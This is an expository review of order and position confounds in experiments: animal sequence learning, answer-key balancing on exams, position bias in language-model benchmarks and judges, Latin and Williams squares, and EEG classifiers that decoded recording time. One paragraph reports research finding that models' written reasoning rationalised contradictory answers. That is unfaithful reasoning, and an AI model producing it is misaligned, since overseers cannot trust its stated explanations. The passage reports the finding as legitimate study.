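The score after a switch can be lower than the learner's real skill. For example, a learner might be able to pick the correct side 70% of the time by looking at the stripes. On the list with 0.8 repeats, it does best by always choosing the last correct side, which scores 80%. If it does the same on a coin-toss list, it scores 50%, even though it could score 70% by using the stripes, and the experimenter may conclude that it can't see them.

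The experimenter should therefore continue with the random order until the old habit has worn off, which can take more than a day, as it did for Fritsche and colleagues' mice. Earlier trials may still have some influence however long the test lasts. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (Urai, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's choices depend on their previous choices even when successive stimuli are unrelated.

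A new order that contradicts the old one exaggerates the loss. If the probability of a repeat changes from 0.8 to 0.2, a learner that chooses the side that was correct last time falls from 80% to 20% correct. Only half of that loss comes from losing a useful cue, and the rest comes from following a cue that is now usually wrong.

Surprise may also slow a learner. In the pigeon experiment, birds that had trained with a fixed order of both pictures and places slowed most when a picture appeared where they had never seen it. They may have hesitated because the display was new, whether or not they had been relying on the order. Blaisdell and Schroeder themselves suggest that the birds had linked each picture with its place in memory.

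Switching from one kind of response to another can itself take time, a delay psychologists call a switch cost. Liao, Kürble and Nieder (2026), in *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows*, trained two crows to call after seeing a blue square and to peck after seeing a yellow circle. On different days the two kinds of trial came in random order, in strict alternation or in blocks of ten. In both the random and the blocked orders, the crows were slower to call after a peck than after another call, but they were no slower to peck after a call than after another peck.

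If an experimenter trained a crow on blocks and then switched to a random order, the share of trials requiring a different response from the last would rise from one in ten to about half. The crow could call more slowly just because it had to switch responses more often. The effect would probably be small. One crow's median time to call was 0.81 seconds in blocks and 0.88 in random order, and the other's was 1.56 and 1.61. When Liao and colleagues compared whole sessions, neither speed nor accuracy differed reliably between the orders. They also note that most studies of birds find no switch costs, although people commonly show them. An experimenter can reduce the problem by comparing only trials that follow the same response, such as calls after calls, much as Curran compared identical pairs of places.

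### Knowledge that a probe misses

A learner may know the order in which items appear and still perform just as well when it changes. The pigeons trained on pictures that appeared in a repeating order but in random places did not slow down when the order changed. Knowing which picture came next would not have told them where to peck, so they might have learned the order without being able to use it. Blaisdell and Schroeder allow for this possibility but conclude that the pigeons had probably not learned the order.

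The result can also depend on how the experimenter breaks the order. One probe swapped two whole displays for birds that had trained with both orders fixed, so each picture stayed in its usual place but appeared at the wrong point in the sequence. The swap slowed these birds much less than the other changes did. If the experimenters had used only this probe, they would have seen little sign that the birds had learned the order.

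Easy trials also fail to show whether an animal has learned the order. A test with only high-contrast patches would not have shown how Fritsche and colleagues' mice used the sequence on faint ones. In Taniuchi's task, a mouse that has learned the order runs fast when it expects food, but so does a mouse that has learned nothing about the order, so only the unrewarded runs can distinguish them.

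## Answer positions in multiple-choice tests for people and language models

Patterns in the answer key of a multiple-choice exam can give answers away, just as patterns in a list of left and right trials can. A student who doesn't know an answer may do better by choosing a position where correct answers are common, or by counting their other answers to see which letter has appeared less often than expected. The order of options also affects language models' scores, although a model that receives each question in a separate call has no other answers to count.

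### Middle positions and balanced keys

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001) found in *Guess Where* that, in single questions, both question writers and guessers prefer the middle options to the first and last, by up to three or four to one. The preference is weaker on real tests. On a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall in the two middle positions, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread.

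In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) estimated that about 57% of guesses on the Israeli university entrance test were middle choices. If guessers chose the two middle positions equally often, they would get 28.5% of questions right when the answer was in the middle and 21.5% when it was at either end. This would explain why Attali and Bar-Hillel found that questions with middle answers were easier and worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

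If exam boards left correct answers where the question writers put them, guessing a middle option would work much better, so most boards rearrange the options until the answer key looks balanced. The makers of the Israeli test had secret rules for this. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each letter had to be correct four to nine times, no letter could be correct more than three times in a row, and no letter could be missing from a stretch of about a dozen questions. They also wanted a few short runs of the same letter. Only about 17% of random keys would meet these rules.

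The makers of the SAT, an American college entrance test, did not publish their rules for placing correct answers, so Bar-Hillel and Attali inferred them from ten published tests. Most of the 1,280 questions had five options. Random answer keys of this size would contain about seven runs of four or more identical letters, but the SATs had none. The correct letter was the same as the previous one 16% of the time instead of the expected 20%. Every letter also appeared at least once as the correct answer in all 30 short sections, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000.

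A student can use this balance without knowing the exact rules. Bar-Hillel and Attali describe an "underdog" strategy, in which the student answers every question they can, counts how often they have used each letter, and gives the least-used letter for all the remaining questions. The same kind of counting averages 6.5 out of ten on balanced left-right lists. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 students at each of nine levels of knowledge, five of which are in the table. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time in the long sections and about 22% in the short ones, some of which had four options.

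| Questions the student knows | Correct guesses in long sections | Correct guesses in short sections | Gain on the verbal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 38% | 13 points |
| 70% | 28% | 34% | 16 points |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 14 points |
| 30% | 24% | 27% | 14 points |
| 10% | 21% | 24% | 10 points |

The SAT gave one mark for a correct answer and took away a quarter for a wrong one. A guess with probability p of being right was therefore worth

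p − (1 − p)/4 marks,

which is zero at p = 0.2. Students who knew 90% of the answers were right on 32% of their verbal guesses, so each guess was worth 0.15 marks, and they gained 1.2 marks in total. Those who knew half the answers gained less per guess but guessed more often, and ended up 2.7 marks ahead. After conversion to the SAT scale, the gain was 10 to 16 points, about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching on the verbal score.

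The other traces of balancing help a guesser less. The correct letter matched the previous question's only 16% of the time, so each of the other four letters was correct about 84/4 = 21% of the time. Avoiding the previous correct letter therefore raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to about 21%.

Few students seem to have noticed any of this. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no mention of the strategy in test-taking guides or preparation courses, though a mathematics professor told them he had used a version of it when he got a perfect score on the SAT maths section.

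They recommend choosing the position of each correct answer at random. No guessing strategy can then beat chance on average, and the exam board can announce its method without helping test-takers guess. The Israeli institute switched to random answer keys in 1999.

A common worry about random answer keys is that a long run of one letter will make students doubt their correct answers. To test this, Bar-Hillel and Attali rearranged an experimental part of the Israeli exam so that the first seven correct answers were B. The 278 people who took the altered maths section and the 235 who took the altered English section did about as well as people who took the original versions. Across the first ten questions of each section, only one of the 20 differences was statistically reliable, and it favoured the version with the run.

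People avoid repeating an answer letter when they have no other information. In another experiment, 141 students saw a question with the correct letter marked but no text beside the letters, and then had to guess the letter for a second question, also without answer text. Only 12 chose the same letter again, compared with about 35 expected from random guessing. In a real exam the habit almost disappears, perhaps because the questions take up all of a student's attention.

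### Questions written by language models

Language models also place correct answers unevenly when they write questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write four-option questions on school subjects. Llama models favoured A, Qwen and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C, much as human writers do. Nearly all ten models rarely made D the correct answer. In the questions by Llama-3.1-8B, A was correct 48% of the time, so a test-taker could score 48% by always choosing A without reading the questions, compared with 25% if the correct answers were evenly placed.

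One measure of unevenness in an answer key adds up how far each letter's share of the answers is from a quarter. Half of this total is the share of answers that would have to move to make the key even. The total was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral-7B, so about a third of Gemini's answers would have to move, compared with about one in nine of Mistral's. Larger models did not generally spread answers more evenly in this task.

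The position of the correct answer seems to be partly settled before a model writes the options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity while it wrote the question, and the classifier predicted the correct answer's position better than chance. By altering this activity in one Llama model, they moved the answer from A to B in up to 22% of cases, compared with 8–10% for random alterations of the same size. But some of the alterations also changed the question itself, for example from one about the largest desert to one about the largest continent.

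Asking for a roughly balanced key spread the correct answers more evenly across positions, especially with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But this can bring back the problem with the old SAT. If a set of 16 questions has exactly four correct answers under each letter, a student who knows 15 of them can work out the last. It is safer to let an ordinary program shuffle the options after the model writes them.

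### Moving the correct answer

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much answer position affects models' accuracy on about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They asked each question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and then D. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points. All eight models ran without their extended reasoning mode, but for the last two columns the prompt made them reason briefly before answering.

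| Model | Answer only | Answer only, five worked examples | Brief reasoning | Brief reasoning, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
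| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Brief reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the evidence is mixed. The smallest model was clearly the worst, yet Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. GPT-5.2 had its largest gap with brief reasoning and worked examples, the condition in which most other models did best.

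A small gap may just mean that a model seldom has to guess. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and, on the other questions, picks position i with probability qᵢ. When the correct answer is always in position i, its score is

sᵢ = k + (1 − k)qᵢ.

The accuracy gap between the best and worst answer positions is (1 − k) times the difference between the largest and smallest q, where k is the share of answers the model knows and q is the share of its guesses that go to a given position. If a model picks A for 40% of its guesses and D for 15%, the gap is 10 points when it knows 60% of the answers and 2 points when it knows 92%, even though its preference for A is equally strong in both cases.

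The four values of q add up to 1, so the average of the four scores is k + (1 − k)/4 whichever letters the model prefers. Position bias therefore helps or harms a model mainly when some letters are correct more often than others. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, using 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. Some models did worse when the correct answer was always D, but the original key used the four letters about equally, and scores on it were close to the average of the scores with the answer fixed at each position.

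English results may not carry over to other languages. Li and colleagues repeated their test with brief reasoning on 1,425 questions in each of four other languages. The gap for GPT-5.2 was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and the gap for Qwen3-32B was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. The gap for DeepSeek-V4 was between 1.6 and 3.4 in all four languages. With this number of questions, a gap of one or two points could arise by chance.

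The extended reasoning mode was also tested, but only on the two DeepSeek models. It reduced the gap for V3.2, while V4 already had little bias without it. The conclusion that reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias therefore rests on one company's models.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each in a separate call. The models answered every question once with its five options in the original order and once with them shuffled. Ku compared the results using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other. If order doesn't affect accuracy, the model should have got about half of these right in the original order and half in the shuffled one.

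| Model | Score, original order | Score, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

None of the eight models had a reliable difference in accuracy. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a further test showed that any effect was smaller than two percentage points.

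Yet a model with a strong position bias could pass McNemar's test. If each letter is correct about equally often in both orders, a model that always guesses A will get some questions right only after the shuffle and about as many right only before it. Ku's counts of the chosen letters are better evidence about position bias. No model's choices differed reliably from an even spread over A to E, and 1,037 answers would probably have been enough to detect an excess of about five percentage points for one letter.

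The two smallest models switched between right and wrong on 25–30% of questions when the order of the options changed, but they were almost as inconsistent when the order stayed the same. When Ku asked each question five times without moving the options, one model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions and the other on 45%. An order-permutation test on a model that answers with some randomness therefore needs repeated trials with the same order for comparison.

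In these experiments, moving the options changes the strongest reasoning models' scores on English-language tests by a few tenths of a percentage point. Gaps of several points remain in small models, in models that answer without reasoning, and in some other languages. The LSAT result may also be partly due to how rarely these models had to guess. A preference for one position could reappear on harder tests, and neither study included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

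### Letters and places

A model that avoids D may be avoiding either the letter or the last place in the list. Lelièvre and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because D was always last. The MMLU experiment has the same limitation.

An experimenter can separate a bias toward a letter from a bias toward a place by printing the labels out of order, for instance with D beside the top option and A beside the third. A model biased toward the letter A will still favour A, while one biased toward the top place will favour the top option whatever its label. With four options, testing the correct answer with every letter in every place takes 4 × 4 = 16 versions of each question. The unusual label order might itself lower accuracy, so the experimenter should compare these versions with one another and not with the usual layout.

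Some evidence suggests that position matters even when answer options have no letters. When Tang and colleagues told ten models to write options without labels, nine put the correct answer first more often than they had with labels. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. The letters had apparently reduced the effect of a preference for the first position.

Models are also sensitive to the position of information in what they read. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and had them write out the answer instead of choosing a letter. In English, moving the document with the answer changed accuracy by 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models did best when that document was near the beginning or end, whereas the first position was generally best in the multiple-choice test.

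The positions people prefer also depend on the task. According to *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, people tend to choose middle options on multiple-choice tests, but candidates on ballots do best when listed first.

### Judging pairs of answers

Developers often have one language model judge the work of others. The judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, as in a multiple-choice question with two options. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and others observed that GPT-4 favoured the answer shown first, which Tang and colleagues mention as an early example of position bias in this task.

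The usual remedy is to ask the judge for a second verdict with the answers swapped, then average the two. This treats both systems fairly, but the average doesn't show how often the judge's two verdicts conflicted. Suppose three judges each compare systems X and Y on 100 requests, in both orders.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X both times | 60 | 40 | 40 |
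| Y both times | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Whichever came first | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Whichever came second | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average share of wins for X | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Judge 1 always sticks to its choice. Judge 2 chooses by position on 40 requests, each of which adds half a win to both systems. On the other requests, it prefers X two times out of three, so averaging makes X's advantage look smaller.

Counting how often a judge picks the first answer would reveal a problem with Judge 2, which does so 70% of the time, but not with Judge 3, which does so 50% of the time. Yet Judge 3 changes its preferred answer on 40 requests when the order is swapped. It may be choosing at random between answers of similar quality, or it may favour the first position for some kinds of request and the second for others. Repeating the requests in the same order would help distinguish these explanations, because random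 choices would vary even then. A report on such a judge should therefore include all four counts.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar contradictions in factual comparisons. They used 4,834 question pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be "yes". Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind.

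GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers most often, on 13% of question pairs. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 0.37% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs, or 0.04%. The written reasoning often made the contradiction look sensible. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. When the question was reversed, it answered "no" again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

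These rates don't measure how often judges err, because comparing two essays is a different task from comparing two facts. As with letters and places, the experiment also doesn't separate two possible habits. A model that answers "yes" to both questions may favour the word "yes" or tend to treat the first-named item as bigger. Asking "Is X smaller than Y?" in both orders would separate these habits, because a model that favours "yes" would answer "yes" both times, while a model that treats the first-named item as bigger would answer "no".

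### Rotating the options

Experimenters can cancel out a preference for certain places by counterbalancing, which means using several orders so that each condition appears equally often in each position. For a question with four options, the simplest way is rotation, in which the first option moves to the end each time:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C | D |
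| Order 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Order 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Order 4 | D | A | B | C |

The letters in the table stand for the texts of the options, and the labels beside them stay in the usual order. The table is a Latin square, in which every item occurs once in each row and once in each column, so each option appears once in each position.

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used rotation to test 230 models that process both images and text. They scored each question by the share of rotations that a model got right. On four-option questions, random guessing averages 25% under this rule, as does always picking the same position. If credit required getting every rotation right, a random guesser would succeed on only (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.4% of four-option questions, and the chance level would differ greatly between questions with few and many options.

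Rotating four answer options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each option in each position once, but it doesn't balance which options follow which. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes directly after B. The same happens with C after B, D after C and A after D. These four pairs fill all twelve neighbouring positions, so the other eight possible pairs never occur.

This matters if one option affects how a model responds to the next, which is a form of what psychologists call a carry-over effect. Suppose B is correct, and a model chooses A when A comes directly before B but chooses B otherwise. If the original order is ABCD, the model answers correctly in only one of the four rotations and scores 25%. A comes directly before B in six of the 24 possible orders, so the model's accuracy over all orders is 75%. If the original order had been ACBD, rotation would never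 have put A directly before B, and the model would have scored 100%.

A Williams square, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, avoids the problem with the same number of presentations:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each option still appears once in each position, and each of the twelve ordered pairs of neighbours now occurs exactly once. A comes directly before B only in the first order, so the model in the example scores 75%, the same as over all 24 orders.

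The first row of the square is 0, 1, 3, 2, where each number stands for one of the four options. The steps between neighbours are 1, 2 and 3, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 3. Each further row adds 1 to every number in the row above, which leaves the steps unchanged. Each option is therefore followed once by each of the other three, which are one, two and three steps ahead of it.

The square does not balance which options are two places apart. A and C, for example, never are, so the effect of one option on another two places away could still distort the score. With five options, as on the LSAT, no single square balances all the neighbours, so the usual solution is to use two squares, with ten orders in total.

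## Brain-recording classifiers that recognised the block and not the picture

The signals that electrodes pick up from the scalp drift during a session, so even half a second of recording contains a rough clue to when it was made. If an experimenter shows all the pictures of dogs first and all the pictures of pizzas later, a program can use that clue alone to distinguish the dog recordings from the pizza recordings.

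In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages at the scalp. They reported that the network was 82.9% accurate at identifying which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Random guessing would be 2.5% accurate.

Six people each saw 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind, for half a second per photograph. The experiment used a block design, in which each person saw all 50 photographs of a kind one after another in a single block, with ten seconds of blank screen between blocks.

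The researchers used 80% of the trials to train the network, 10% to choose its settings and 10% to test it. Each block therefore supplied, on average, 40 training trials and five test trials. If the split was random, about 96% of the test photographs had a training photograph immediately before or after them.

### How drift identifies the block

EEG signals drift as the gel under the electrodes dries and the electrodes shift slightly. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, add that participants may start out nervous and then relax, grow drowsy or hungry, or begin to squint as their eyes tire. Brain rhythms also strengthen and weaken over minutes. All these changes make the signal autocorrelated.

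Suppose the voltage at one electrode rises steadily from 0 to 40 microvolts over 40 blocks. Trials in the first block lie between 0 and 1 microvolt, those in the second between 1 and 2, and so on. If other fluctuations are small, a program trained on trials from every block can identify a test trial's block from this voltage alone. Real drift goes up and down, so two distant blocks may have the same voltage at one electrode, but they are unlikely to match at all 128 electrodes in the experiment.

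Each block showed only one kind of object, so a program that can identify the block can also identify the kind of object. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock". In this experiment, the time of each recording and a copy of the schedule would have been enough to score 100%.

### Five tests of the result

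Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested whether the network had recognised the pictures or the blocks. They reanalysed the original data and made new recordings of six people. Most of the detailed figures below come from their earlier version of the paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), which included only one of the six. The other five later showed the same broad pattern.

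They first tried other classifiers on the original data. The 2017 team's program scored 93.7%, a support vector machine (an older and simpler method) scored 94.0%, and a different kind of neural network scored 97.4%. The high accuracy therefore did not depend on the design of the 2017 network.

Li and colleagues then reduced each trial to a single one-millisecond sample from a random moment while the picture was on the screen. The original network still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so the network did not need to follow that response and could use a signal that stayed much the same throughout the trial. This test alone does not show whether that signal came from the block or from looking at a certain kind of object.

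For the second test, they showed new participants the same photographs in two sessions. One session copied the original block design. The other showed photographs of all kinds in random order, an interleaved design that brain researchers call a rapid-event design. The first two columns of results in the table show one participant's scores.

| Classifier | Block design | Interleaved design | Interleaved design, one arbitrary label per block |
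|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 63.1% | 0.7% | 76.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 100.0% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | 100.0% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Simple neural network | 21.9% | 1.5% | 37.8% |
| Convolutional network | 85.9% | 2.1% | 95.4% |

The classifiers scored high in the block design, so the result did not depend on the first laboratory's equipment. They scored near chance in the interleaved design, where timing no longer indicated a picture's category, so they could not recognise the pictures, at least with 50 photographs per category.

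The third test used blocks the classifier had not seen in training. The original data contain only one block of each kind per person, so Li and colleagues had to train on five people and test on the sixth. Accuracy fell to about 3%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because EEG differs a great deal between people, so a classifier that recognised pictures might fail on a new person too.

In the new recordings, five participants completed the block design twice, with the kinds of picture in the same order both times. Classifiers trained on one run and tested on the other did much worse than within a run, but still beat chance when the signal was unfiltered. One participant also had a third run with the kinds in a different order, and accuracy across runs with different orders was at chance. The above-chance accuracy therefore seems to have come from similar drift in the two same-order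 runs, such as a participant tiring at the same rate in both.

In the fourth test, Li and colleagues returned to the interleaved recordings, where photographs came in groups of 50 with a pause after each group. They gave every trial in a group the same arbitrary label, so the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. The support vector machine's accuracy rose from 2.7% on the real labels to 100% on the arbitrary ones, as the last column of the table shows. The test shows that high accuracy requires no information about the pictures, although it does not show that the original recordings contain no such information.

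The last test removed the drift with a high-pass filter, which keeps fast changes in a signal and discards slow ones. The 2017 paper described such filtering, but the 2017 team later told Li and colleagues that the description was a misprint. When Li and colleagues filtered the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%, or to just under 30% with gentler filters. Most of its accuracy had therefore depended on slow changes. The remaining 30% is twelve times chance, and the two teams disagree about where it comes from.

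### The reply and the long sessions

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues accept that drift inflated the 2017 result but argue that it explains little of what remains after proper filtering. When only activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second was used from the original data, their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8% and the 2017 network scored 21.8%.

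They supported this with two control experiments. In the first, they used the trained classifiers to label recordings of the blank screens between blocks. If drift identified the blocks, the classifiers should have chosen the kind of picture shown just before or just after. Two of the 40 possible labels counted as correct for each recording, so chance was 5%. The classifiers scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

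The second control was a new interleaved recording. Accuracy was at chance with the real labels, as Li and colleagues had found. It rose to between 5.1% and 11.4% with arbitrary block labels, still far below the scores in the table above. Palazzo and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 2.5%. But 1,000 photographs in groups of 50 make only 20 groups, so chance may have been 5%, which would make the effect of drift even smaller.

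Palazzo and colleagues attribute the large drift that Li and colleagues found to long sessions. The original experiment had a break after every ten blocks, whereas Li and colleagues recorded all 40 in one session of more than 23 minutes and reported no breaks. Palazzo and colleagues argue that people passively watching pictures for that long stop paying attention, which weakens the brain's response to the pictures and leaves mostly drift in the recording. They also argue that showing different kinds of pictures in quick succession produces overlapping responses, so an interleaved design makes the task harder than it needs to be.

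The difference in length is real but smaller than they suggest. They put the original sessions at about four minutes, but that excludes the blank screens. With the blanks, ten blocks take almost six minutes and 40 take just over 23 minutes. Their evidence that drift grows with session length comes mainly from comparing their recordings with those of Li and colleagues, which differ in equipment and participants as well as length.

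The controls have weaknesses too. A person's brain activity and eye movements change when the pictures stop, so a blank-screen recording may resemble neither neighbouring block even if drift distinguishes the blocks from each other. The low scores on arbitrary labels also depend partly on the filter and the classifier. With a filter that kept 14 to 70 cycles per second, EEG-ChannelNet scored 15.8% on arbitrary labels, against 40.5% on the real labels in the block design. This gap is the best evidence in the reply that the network used the pictures, but the two sets of recordings also had different breaks and numbers of trials, so the gap cannot be attributed to the pictures alone.

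Palazzo and colleagues also argue that combining data from several people protects against drift, because each person's signal drifts differently. In another of their experiments, however, it gave little protection to EEG-ChannelNet, the network that scored 48.8%. They deliberately filtered the data incorrectly to create a strong artificial pattern over time, then compared training on each person separately with training on all six together. Combining people lowered the score of Li and colleagues' convolutional network from 66.8% to 8.7%, but raised EEG-ChannelNet's from 80.3% to 91.6%.

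### Forty thousand photographs and ten watermelons

Ahmed and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Li, answered some of the complaints with a much larger interleaved experiment. One man looked at 40,000 photographs, 1,000 of each kind, over ten sessions. Each picture appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which reduced the overlap between responses. He usually took a break after about three runs, though each run still lasted 20 minutes. His averaged EEG showed a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so he was evidently watching.

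The best of eight classifiers scored 7.0%, and EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.5%, exactly chance. More data seemed unlikely to help, since accuracy stopped improving after about half the trials. The recordings did contain some information about the pictures. A support vector machine distinguished two kinds of picture with 70.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%, although this was the best result among 780 pairs.

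The argument continued in the journal that had published Li and colleagues. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind, three of Li's co-authors, published a comment in 2023 whose title calls the other team's approach "still an ineffective method", and a rebuttal followed.

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted EEG caps to ten watermelons to obtain recordings without brain activity. They recorded each watermelon for more than an hour, cut the recordings into 40 blocks of 50 half-second trials, following the 2017 schedule, and labelled each block with a kind of object. A simple network predicted the assigned label with 88.8% accuracy. It scored 69.8% on recordings of people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the pictures.

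Xu and colleagues also left six of the 40 kinds out of training, then tested the network on trials from those six. It could not answer correctly, but about 79% of its answers for watermelons and 78% for people were kinds shown in neighbouring blocks. This suggests that it had learned to recognise when a trial was recorded and was choosing the training kind shown closest to that time.

The watermelon recordings show that drift alone can produce a score like the one from 2017. They cannot show how much of the filtered score of 48.8% came from drift, which is still disputed. The evidence favours Li and colleagues, because Palazzo and colleagues themselves got chance results when they interleaved the pictures, and a far larger interleaved experiment reached only 7%. But tired participants and overlapping responses may have lowered those scores, so they do not set a firm limit on what EEG can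 reveal. A fairer test would use short sessions with several blocks of each kind of picture, change the order of the blocks between sessions, and test the classifier only on sessions it had not been trained on.

### Why filtering and random splitting do not help

The original recordings cannot settle the dispute because each kind of object occurs at only one time for each person. Suppose that seeing a dog adds an amount a to the signal, and that recording during block 7 adds an amount d. A trial from the dog block is then

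x = a + d + noise.

If block 7 contains all the dogs and nothing else, the recordings determine only the sum a + d. Increasing a by 5 and reducing d by 5 would leave every trial unchanged, so no classifier or statistical method can separate the two from these data alone. If the experimenter had also shown dogs in block 23, the difference between the two blocks would have shown some of the effect of time.

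A filter changes the effects of both time and the picture on the signal, but still leaves only their sum. It would solve the problem if time affected the signal only at frequencies absent from the brain's response. Palazzo and colleagues argue that activity at 55 to 95 cycles per second is too fast to be affected by slow changes. But the strength of a fast rhythm can change slowly, just as a high-pitched hum can gradually get louder. Squinting, for example, adds high-frequency muscle activity. A high-pass filter would keep this activity, and its strength would still carry information about time. Xu and colleagues found that their network could identify blocks from every frequency band they tried.

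Splitting the trials at random does not help either, because shuffling them after the experiment does not change when they were recorded. A random split estimates how well the classifier would do on more trials from the same 40 blocks. In all of those trials, the correct label can be predicted from either the time or the picture, so a classifier that has learned only the time will still score well.

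### Keeping whole blocks together

A block-wise split instead puts all the trials from a block into either the training set or the test set. Whether this works depends on the order in which the experimenter recorded the classes.

| Order of recording | Random split of trials | Whole blocks or sessions kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| One block per class | Time gives the answer | Training has no examples of the tested class |
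| Two sessions, same order of classes | Time gives the answer | Time since the start can still help |
| Two sessions, different orders | Time gives the answer | Time is no longer a reliable guide |
| Classes interleaved at random | Time does not help | Time does not help |

Ahmed and colleagues describe a later experiment by another team that belongs in the second row. That team trained its classifier on one session and tested it on another, but showed the classes in the same order in both.

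Schroeder and colleagues measured how the way data is split into training and test sets affects accuracy, using brain recordings of 74 people doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. Ignoring the blocks when splitting the data changed accuracy by up to 12.7 percentage points for one type of classifier and up to 30.4 for another. Comparing two classifiers with a random split could therefore favour the one that is better at exploiting differences in timing.

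As Schroeder and colleagues describe it, White and Power (2023) ran a version of the arbitrary-label test in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, using recordings of people's emotional states and randomly reassigning the labels of half the blocks. Accuracy with a random split did not fall, so the classifiers had not needed information about emotion to reach that accuracy. According to White's (2024) thesis on the same work, random splitting inflated accuracy by up to 25% in a new experiment.

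White and Power also found that block-wise splits could underestimate accuracy. A classifier may learn features specific to the training blocks, which are useless in new ones, even though it could have learned the real difference between the classes. White recommends taking fewer samples from each long trial and reporting results for both kinds of split.

### Later cases

The problem extends beyond the 2017 recordings. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classified EEG data and judged that about a third had a similar flaw, about a third did not, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. In about a dozen papers, researchers took data from a well-designed block experiment and introduced the flaw when they reused the data for classification.

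A classifier's errors can sometimes reveal that it learned to recognise the block. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that tried to identify the letter a person was writing, using data from a block design. It often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, as well as letters with similar pen strokes. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, these neighbours were also close in time, so the classifier may have learned when each letter was recorded and mistaken one block for the one beside it.

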